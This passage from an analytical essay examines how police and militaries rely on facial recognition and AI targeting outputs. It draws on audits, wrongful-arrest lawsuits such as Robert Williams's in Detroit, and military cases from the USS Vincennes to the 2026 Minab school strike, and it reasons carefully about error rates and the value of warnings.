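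The ICO's audits mainly check compliance with data protection law. It audited five forces and published its overall findings in August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that compliance was inconsistent and that the forces wholly or partly accepted all 107 recommendations, which covered areas such as training, record-keeping and checks for accuracy and bias. Forces may not carry out the recommendations they accepted, and doing so would not in itself show that officers make better decisions. In 2025 the ICO warned that its first audit, of South Wales and Gwent, did not give all forces "the green light", and said that other forces should learn from that audit's criticisms too (ICO, 2025).

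Before a data protection audit, Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras because of possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the audit still found "reasonable" assurance for live use and "high" assurance for searches of stored images. These ratings measure how well the force managed data protection risks, not how often its matches were right.

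Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) compares two independent tests of the force's facial recognition cameras, one by the University of Cambridge and one by the National Physical Laboratory. Both found that the system was better at recognising Black men than any other group, but only the Cambridge study found the difference statistically significant.

### Scottish searches that led nowhere

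The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24 produced 81 matches or leads. Almost 98% of searches produced none. Searches of the Police National Database produced 57 leads from 3,813 searches, a success rate of 1.5%. Searches of a separate database of child abuse images produced 24 leads from 193 searches, or 12%.

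The Scottish figure of 1.5% is far below the 56% of searches that produced a potential match under the police chiefs' lower threshold. The 56% includes any candidate the software returned, while the 1.5% seems to include only matches that somebody considered useful. If the searches were otherwise similar, about 97% of those that returned a candidate would have produced no useful match. This comparison is rough because Scotland's custody photographs were of low quality, which could have caused the software to miss people who were on file.

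Despite the low success rate, 57 leads could easily justify 3,813 searches if each takes a few minutes, especially in serious cases. Staff told the reviewers that the searches were useful, and the Commissioner judged them lawful and ethical. But Police Scotland did not collect data on their effectiveness, so nobody could say how many leads identified the right person. The reviewers also noted that the algorithms were not accredited to an international scientific or forensic standard.

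### Wrong alerts in Western Australia

The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page gives final figures for a trial of live cameras that ended on 31 October 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065% and calls this a high level of accuracy.

The published rate is a share of all the faces scanned. The nine errors are 3.1% of alerts, nearly 5,000 times the published rate and about six times the Metropolitan Police's 0.5%.

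Scanning a larger crowd lowers the published error rate without making the alerts more reliable. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces (16% of the trial's total) but raised only 15 alerts (5% of the total). If the force had scanned another million people without an alert, its published error rate would have fallen to 0.00038%, but 3.1% of alerts would still have been wrong.

An alert that is right 97% of the time is a sound reason to speak to someone. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and officers made 122 arrests during the trial. But nine errors are too few to show whether the system treats groups equally, unless the difference is extreme. The 97% figure also doesn't account for wanted people the system missed.

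### Plans for a new law

HMICFRS found that no comprehensive law covers police facial recognition, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they must apply. The Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025 and promised in November 2026 to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. According to LBC, the plan would let police use live cameras only where they believe wanted people may be present. That would limit where police use live cameras, but the inspectors' criticisms were about searches of stored images and what investigators do with the results.

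The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, and Biometric Update lists several with their deadlines. By 30 June 2027, the Home Office should consider new legislation and a statutory code of practice for searches of stored images, and every force should have its own policy. By the end of 2027, forces should collect the data needed to judge outcomes, and the government should set up independent oversight. Scotland already has a statutory code on biometric data, which its parliament approved in 2022. The ICO supports clearer legal safeguards but wants them to build on existing data protection law.

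The inspectorate also wants the new national system running, with mandatory training, by December 2027. The Idemia algorithm was still being tested in November 2026. If the old algorithm stays in use until the deadline, police will have relied for more than three years on software they knew to be biased.

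## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

British inspectors reported that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a face match. American lawsuits show in detail how this happens, because courts can make the police hand over emails and answer questions under oath. In several of these cases, the police already had a written warning that a match was not grounds for an arrest. The court papers show what the police did with that warning, but can't show what the same officers would have done without it.

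### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Cameras filmed him from above in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later the Michigan State Police compared one frame from the footage with about 49 million images, including driving licence and arrest photographs. They sent the Detroit police a report naming Robert Williams, who was innocent.

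The report carried a warning in bold capitals: "It is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." Probable cause is the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest. According to the warning, the report was also not a positive identification, and police needed to investigate further. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from the lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped Williams bring, quotes the warning. Police still arrested Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

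The table shows what information each person had and what they passed on. It draws on the complaint, the State Police analyst's testimony in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), and the findings in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023). Williams's lawyers hired King, a facial recognition researcher.

| Step | What the sender had | What the recipient got |
|---|---|---|
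| Software to analyst | Comparisons with 49 million images by two algorithms, from the companies Rank One and NEC | Two lists of 243 candidates, with Williams ninth on Rank One's and absent from NEC's |
| Analyst to reviewer and Detroit police | Both lists, and notes that rated the picture "poor" and eight features of the head and face as obstructed or not visible | One name, two pictures and the warning |
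| Detectives to line-up witness | The warning | News that facial recognition had found a match |
| Detective to magistrate | The warning, the poor picture and a witness who had seen only the video | A "hit" and a line-up identification |

The State Police did not pass on the most useful information. The analyst testified that a score appeared below each picture but that she didn't look at it, and that she did nothing about Williams's absence from NEC's list. King adds that the matching photograph came from an expired licence. Williams's current licence photograph was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it. The analyst did not check which licence she was looking at. She testified that she liked how the tips of his ears compared with the thief's, although her notes listed the ears as obstructed or not visible. Her reviewer, who saw neither the lists nor the notes, approved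 the lead in four minutes.

The warning reached Detroit, but it didn't explain what further investigation should involve, so the detective, Donald Bussa, could believe he was following it when he arranged a line-up. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but the shop's staff did not take part. Bussa instead showed the line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She held a still from it while looking at the line-up, so she was repeating the analyst's comparison.

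Bussa's warrant request stated that "facial recognition came back with a hit". It did not mention the quality of the picture or that the contractor had not seen the theft. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video, so they had little chance of noticing the problem.

Detroit police later concluded that their current policy would have prevented the arrest, according to slides that the ACLU published as *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024). The department had no such policy when it requested the search. By September 2019, more than three months before officers arrested Williams for shoplifting, it had limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, but nobody had applied the new rule to pending warrants.

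### Why the line-up was poor corroboration

When a facial recognition search leads police to a suspect, a witness who then picks him out may only be noticing the resemblance that the software found. The identification would be independent evidence if a fingerprint had led police to him, because an innocent man found that way would resemble the culprit only by coincidence.

In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, written for Williams's lawyers, the psychologist Kovera (2023) explains how this biases a line-up. Detroit police took the other five photographs, known as fillers, from a collection of saved pictures. The software had picked Williams out of millions, so he probably looked more like the culprit than any of the fillers did. Choosing fillers who look like the suspect doesn't solve the problem, because they don't necessarily look like the culprit.

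An experiment that Kovera cites gives an idea of the size of the effect. People compared a man standing in front of them with ten photographs. When one of the photographs showed him, 67% picked it, and when none did, 38% still picked somebody. If those mistaken picks were spread evenly across the ten photographs, an innocent suspect would have about a 4% chance of being chosen, and a guilty one would be about 18 times as likely to be chosen. If half the mistaken picks instead went to the software's candidate because he looks most like the culprit, an innocent candidate's chance would rise to 19%, and a guilty suspect would be only 3.5 times as likely to be chosen.

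If a candidate had a 4% chance of being the culprit, as in the earlier hypothetical search, being picked from the fair line-up would raise that chance to 44%, while being picked from the contaminated one would raise it to only 14%. The 14% figure assumes that half the mistaken picks fall on the candidate, but a pick from the contaminated line-up would be weaker evidence even if the exact share were different.

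The Detroit line-up was also flawed because the contractor knew about the software's match, and Bussa, who knew which photograph showed the suspect, stayed in the room. The contractor took seven minutes to choose, whereas accurate witnesses usually take seconds. This delay is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems, because the research on speed mostly concerns people who are remembering a face, and she was comparing pictures.

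### Jalil Richardson and the "85 percent match"

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, learned that a car he had bought in a supermarket car park was stolen. Police ran a face search on surveillance footage, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

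The 85% was a similarity score, but it is easy to read as an 85% chance of guilt. Richardson's wife said an officer gave the figure as the reason for the charge. Even a high score can come from a false match. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* covers a lawsuit over an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, that used different software. In that case, a former security guard described up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. The casino's security director estimated that about 10% of alerts were false, while the guard put it closer to half.

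The State Attorney's Office told Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, that the match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause. The witnesses, the buyer and his brother, each viewed a line-up after the search. One resemblance could account for the match and both identifications, so they may not be three separate pieces of evidence. Kovera notes that in 32% of the mistaken-identification cases in one database of exonerations, several witnesses had picked the same innocent person.

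A call to Richardson's employer could have uncovered the time cards. In the earlier table of steps, a 10% chance of guilt justified such a call, while an arrest required 90%. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that facial recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it was wrong to assume it had been the deciding factor. Reason found no other investigative technique in the case apart from the line-ups.

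The same office also arrested a man after the software had apparently recognised the right face. A sex offender had copied two photographs from the man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that police searched for the face and arrested the man. Showing the officers an accurate error rate would not have helped, because they needed to ask who had sent the photographs.

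### Kimberlee Williams and the undisclosed search

In December 2019 a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a bank in Potomac, Maryland. The bank's investigator posted her picture on CrimeDex, an online network for police and company investigators. Someone replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and says she had never been to Maryland.

*‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, quotes two emails from the investigator, the second of which left out the uncertainty. The investigator first told police in Montgomery County that a respondent had "suggested, using facial recognition software" that Williams was the suspect. About a week later, the investigator wrote to two neighbouring counties that the woman in their cases "was recognized" as Williams. Police there could easily have assumed that someone who knew Williams had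 recognised her.

The Montgomery detective did not mention facial recognition when applying for charges. Officers in all three counties compared the pictures by eye, and two of the forces also cited Williams's past convictions for cheque fraud. Those convictions were some evidence against her because the crimes were similar. But the investigator's email mentioned arrest photographs, and anyone matched from a collection of those would have a police record. Williams spent six months in jail before the last charges were dropped, and it was years before she learned about the facial recognition search.

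Anne Arundel County police, one of the three forces, said that they corroborate outside tips independently and that a judicial officer reviews all charges. But a judicial officer who doesn't know that a name came from an anonymous face search has no reason to ask how reliable the search was. A duty to disclose known searches might not have helped in Anne Arundel, because the email to its police did not mention a search. The duty would also have had to require officers to ask where the name came from.

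Courts may also not hear about evidence that police have the wrong person. In another Florida case, police sought a warrant for Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the crime. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that police did not tell the court that number-plate cameras had no record of his car near the scene, or that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer.

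### From warnings to binding rules

Officials usually blame the investigators rather than the software. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called the Robert Williams case "shoddy investigative work", according to ClickOnDetroit (2020). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system that Florida forces share, told Biometric Update that results are never "matches" and that failures to investigate are "a people problem". The court papers partly support this, because officers had information that should have stopped them. But if people predictably misuse a result, a force can change the rules for using it.

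Two neighbouring police forces in North Dakota responded differently to the same facial recognition match. Clearview AI's software linked Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, to a series of bank thefts. Her lawsuit alleges that West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while Fargo police obtained a warrant. She spent nearly six months in jail. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo's policy forbids officers to rely on a match alone. The software's output doesn't explain the different decisions, since both forces had the same match, but one case isn't enough to show that the policy does.

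Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024 turned the advice on his search report into rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The main terms appear in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024):

- Police may not hold a line-up on the basis of a face match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
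- A match plus a line-up identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence that establishes probable cause, and two supervisors must sign off.
- Search forms must record the quality of the picture and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but did not come up. If anyone is charged, the prosecutor gets the forms.
- Witnesses see one photograph at a time, may not hear about the match, and must state how confident they are. The line-up may not use the photograph that the software found.

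The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used a facial recognition search to get a warrant. It paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

The requirement for independent evidence matters most. Using a different photograph helps little because the candidate still looks like the culprit. Bussa had used Williams's newer licence photograph. The forms would have exposed weaknesses that stayed in the analyst's files, including the fact that neither algorithm returned that newer photograph.

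### Fewer searches in Detroit

Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The settlement can't account for the whole fall, because it took effect midway through 2024. The police chief had already announced in August 2023 that officers must have other evidence, after police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. The county prosecutor declines cases that rest on an uncorroborated match, according to Hour Detroit's *A Local Case Amplifies Opposition To Facial Recognition Technology*. Three lawsuits may also have discouraged detectives from running searches, and any fall in violent crime would have left fewer cases that qualified for one.

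Fewer searches could mean more unsolved crimes. Police ran nine searches in 2025, 91 fewer than in 2023, and one of the nine produced a lead. At that rate, another 91 searches would have produced about ten leads. The true number could be higher or lower, because detectives may now save searches for their most promising pictures or for cases where everything else has failed. Some of those leads would also have pointed to innocent people.

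Craig defended the software by citing an arrest over a triple shooting in 2019, so the benefit can be significant. But in 2020 Detroit police did not publish how many cases the technology had helped solve, according to WDET's *Duggan Defends Facial Recognition Tech After Detroit Police Misidentify Black Man*. Without that figure, nobody can weigh the leads lost by limiting its use against the wrongful arrests avoided. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, considers it "a good thing" if police hardly use the technology.

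The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests includes none in Detroit after 2023, but this is weak evidence that the rules work. Even if one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be a 69% chance of seeing none in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025.

### Counting the known cases

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that the ACLU's list of people wrongfully arrested after facial recognition searches had 14 names in April 2026. The ACLU counted 15 by June. The latest figure, at least 16, comes from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research organisation. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* repeated it from Fox News in September.

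The count partly depends on when cases become public. In January 2025 the Washington Post knew of at least eight cases, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Eleven of the 14 arrests on the April list had happened by then. Other cases may remain unknown because police often don't tell defendants about a facial recognition search.

Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of searches, which nobody has for the whole country. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be one in 6,250 if police had run 100,000 searches, and one in 625,000 if they had run ten million. For the same reason, the list can't show how much of the problem comes from racial bias in the software. Most of the people on it are Black, but that also depends on whom police search for. In Detroit, all nine searches in 2025 were for Black males.

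The list also cannot show how often a printed warning works. If an officer reads the warning, calls the candidate's employer and drops the lead, nobody has a reason to sue, so the case does not appear on the list.

Detroit in 2023 is a rare example where figures are available for both facial recognition searches and known wrongful arrests. There was one known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's, in 100 searches. With only one arrest to go on, the true rate of wrongful arrests per search could plausibly be anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%.

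## Military strikes and shootdowns

Outsiders know less about military mistakes than about mistaken arrests. Someone arrested by mistake can sue the police and obtain the emails behind the arrest, whereas after a mistaken air strike, the armed force that fired usually investigates itself and decides what to publish. Nobody can therefore compare commanders who saw a system's limits with commanders who didn't. But in a few cases, outsiders can piece together what was on the screen, what other people knew and what the crew or commander did.

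### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. The plane was climbing, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it from a small display and compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing or descending. They also looked for the flight, which had left 27 minutes late, in an airline timetable and didn't find it.

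One operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others then called out that the plane was descending and speeding up. About seven minutes after the plane took off, the captain ordered the crew to fire.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. He concluded that the F-14 code had probably come from a military aircraft at the airport, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The military punished nobody, but Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, recommended making altitude easier to see.

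Later researchers proposed an explanation that puts more of the blame on the display. Two ships had each given the airliner a track number. The system kept one number and reassigned the other to an American plane that was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read the American plane's altitude instead of the airliner's.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

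As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile.

The label on the Tornado did not show the crew that the software defined such missiles loosely, using criteria that covered types from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it also had no link to its headquarters, which might have known about the plane. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

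The British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operators had learned to trust the software. Such trust might suit a heavy missile attack, but allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

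A general warning such as "The classification may be wrong" might have made the Patriot crew hesitate, but it could have given people on the Vincennes another reason to disregard correct data. The Vincennes crew needed an arrow showing that the plane was climbing, and the Patriot crew needed to know that Iraq was unlikely to be using the kind of missile named on the screen.

### Lavender's known error rate

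In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

Unlike the crews in the two shootdowns, the people using Lavender reportedly had an estimate of its error rate. Intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% were correct. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of the lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Officers also said the army had allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

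The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Israeli officers had authority to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and that estimates of how many civilians were nearby often relied on phone use across a whole neighbourhood. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of October 2023 but said it followed the law. That reporting supports the account of looser limits on civilian deaths, but it is still disputed whether 20-second reviews were typical.

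If the six officers are right, nobody held back because of the error rate once the system was in use. A result of 90% was good enough for approval, and officers then tolerated the 10% error rate. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who did not belong on it. An average can't show which names are wrong, so an officer could respond to it only by rejecting the whole list or by investigating each name, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

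The number of permitted civilian deaths affected the civilian death toll more than the error rate did. If the army carried out 100 strikes that each killed 15 bystanders, perfect identification would mean 15 civilian deaths for every militant killed. With 10% errors, the strikes would kill 90 militants, 10 wrongly identified people and 1,500 bystanders, or about 17 civilians for every militant. An officer told to accept 15 bystander deaths per strike could easily see the error rate as a detail. But the 10 mistaken strikes are a separate legal problem, because killing the wrong person brings no military advantage to weigh against the bystanders' deaths.

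If the army's account is right, the 90% figure applies only to a first list, and analysts removed many of the mistakes. The army could support its account by publishing the share of names that analysts rejected.

### The record of the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's Project Maven began by training software to recognise objects in drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff plan strikes. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An official of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped find them. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, says this was the first time the US military publicly linked particular strikes to the software.

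According to Military Times, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. The article also describes an experimental Air Force system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 while reporting 90% confidence. An operator who believed that confidence figure would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 targets, but the system would have made about 75. The general in charge said the system performed poorly because it had been trained on the wrong data.

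A correct detection can also lead to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the vehicle was carrying a farm worker, Barakat, and two friends. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The software had correctly detected the vehicle but had no information about who was inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

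### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

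Military records listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff loaded it into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

The listing had once been correct. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) describes satellite pictures from 2013 that show the school building and a naval base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Pictures from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch, and in December 2025 dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing. The school also had a website.

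At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a computer system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that people reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the database. One reason may be that Iran's navy was not a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data. According to The New York Times (2026), the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

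In the last days of February, staff were preparing an attack that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Maven let them do in minutes much of the work that used to take hours. Some Central Command staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

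The staff who expected a flag had therefore taken its absence as a sign that the record was sound. If Maven did not check for old records, the lack of a warning was no more informative than the empty register search in the earlier example. A line such as "use of building last confirmed: 2013" would have shown them that somebody still had to check. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

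### Old records or too little time

Two weeks after the first reports, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* against blaming the software. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign said the site was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. They described AI as mainly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets, not for reassessing buildings already on a list. Albergotti added that AI might have prevented the mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images would have revealed the school.

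How much the AI contributed is also unclear. Military Times reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times reports a smaller role, in which Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Investigators examined whether any AI model was to blame. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg named excessive reliance on AI as one of several causes.

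Others blame the speed. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested one for Minab. The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who assess the risk to civilians, leaving one person at Central Command, down from ten. None of these specialists reviewed the site. It is uncertain whether they would have found the mistake, but their work includes mapping where civilians are.

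These explanations are compatible. The database was wrong for about ten years, so lack of time in February does not explain why nobody corrected it. But the final review was the last chance to catch the error, and haste made catching it less likely. The haste was also partly a choice. If comparing a recent photograph with the record took 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or a week's work for six or seven people. Software that prepares a target list in minutes could free enough staff to do this, but at Minab, planners seem to have used the time saved to strike more targets sooner.

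*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Minab illustrates the problem. Targets normally pass through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but these checks are not independent if everyone relies on the same outdated record. Directive 3000.09 might not have helped, because it does not seem to cover software that only nominates targets.

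### What officials have found about Minab

In March the Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate the Iran school strike. Egypt Independent reported that the findings reached Central Command in April, and cited an official who attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to wait until after the elections at the earliest to release the report. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand it over.

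On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through an indiscriminate attack. The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

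The mission's account differs from Bloomberg's on the intelligence behind the strike. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners needed to see how reliable and recent that intelligence was, as well as how old the building's label was. A commander's presence would also increase the expected military advantage, which matters for proportionality. If the strike was based only on an old label, there was no real military advantage, and the main failure was in verifying the target.

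Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the strike was not a blameless mistake, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Whether it was a crime depends on what those responsible knew. The UN mission concluded that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Disclosure therefore also has a legal effect, since a commander who approves a strike after reading "use of building last confirmed: 2013" can't later plead ignorance. This may give the commander a reason to wait, but it may also give an institution a reason not to display such information.

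### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's analysis covers a longer period. Airwars and The Intercept published it together in November 2026, The Intercept under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Drawing on *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi writes that Maven came into use in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase. The United States had by then been carrying out raids and drone strikes in the country for over a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm rose after the software arrived, and that there is no evidence it made targeting more accurate.

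The finding counts against the claim that AI automatically protects civilians. It does not show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed that year. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), that removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes. Looser rules would probably have led to more civilian deaths even without Maven.

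The number of attacks also rose. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports older Airwars figures. They compare presidencies rather than the periods before and after Maven, but they show why it matters whether an analyst measures total deaths or deaths per attack.

| | Bush and Obama | Trump's first term |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed and alleged US actions | 67 | 276 |
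| Alleged civilian deaths | 59–157 | 134–174 |
| Alleged deaths per action | 0.9–2.3 | 0.5–0.6 |

On these figures, deaths probably rose in total but fell per action. The fall is not evidence that Maven helped, because Trump's first term began almost a year before the software arrived and the kinds of attack may also have changed.

The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91–167 civilian deaths since 2007, fewer than the older totals, so the total depends heavily on which allegations an analyst accepts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so a change in how thoroughly people looked for deaths could be mistaken for a change in the number of deaths. Relaxed standards could also hide some civilian deaths, because the military may count more of the dead as combatants.

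Secrecy makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so researchers have to compare all strikes before a date with all strikes after it. If Maven contributed to one strike in five and doubled the civilian deaths in those strikes, the average for all strikes would rise by only 20%. If it halved them, the average would fall by only 10%. A change in the rules could easily hide effects that small or be mistaken for them.

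### What inquiries and casualty counts can establish

Whether an attack in war is proportionate depends on what the commander expected when ordering it. A good inquiry can reconstruct those expectations from screens, messages and interviews. Investigators might find that the screen showed no date for a building's label, or that the estimate of civilians nearby was zero because nobody had looked for any. But inquiries, like lawsuits over wrongful arrests, mostly follow cases that went badly, so they seldom cover attacks that commanders cancelled because of a warning.

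An inquiry can also cover less than outsiders want to know. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023) acknowledged that a 2018 strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child, but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. That finding does not settle whether the procedures required enough checks, or whether the expected military advantage justified the risk.

Casualty counts cover many more attacks, but they record only the harm, not the expected military advantage. A death toll, whether zero or ten civilians, therefore can't establish whether an attack was reckless or lawful. A legal researcher quoted in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a report on an investigation of 884 air operations, said that casualty figures cannot prove illegality by themselves, but can indicate it when combined with the intelligence, the choice of weapon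 and the precautions taken.

Governments withhold those details. Even basic information has become scarcer in Somalia, where the United States carried out at least 207 strikes from January 2025 to July 2026, compared with 48 under President Biden. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reports that the US military's Africa Command no longer publishes casualty assessments and sometimes omits where a strike took place.

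The Pentagon could publish more about past strikes without exposing its sources. For each strike, it could report whether Maven contributed, how many civilian deaths planners expected and how many a later assessment found. If planners expected no civilian deaths in 100 strikes and assessors found some in 20 of them, the estimates were too low, whether people or software produced them. Before approving a strike, a commander could then check how often earlier estimates of no civilian deaths had been wrong.
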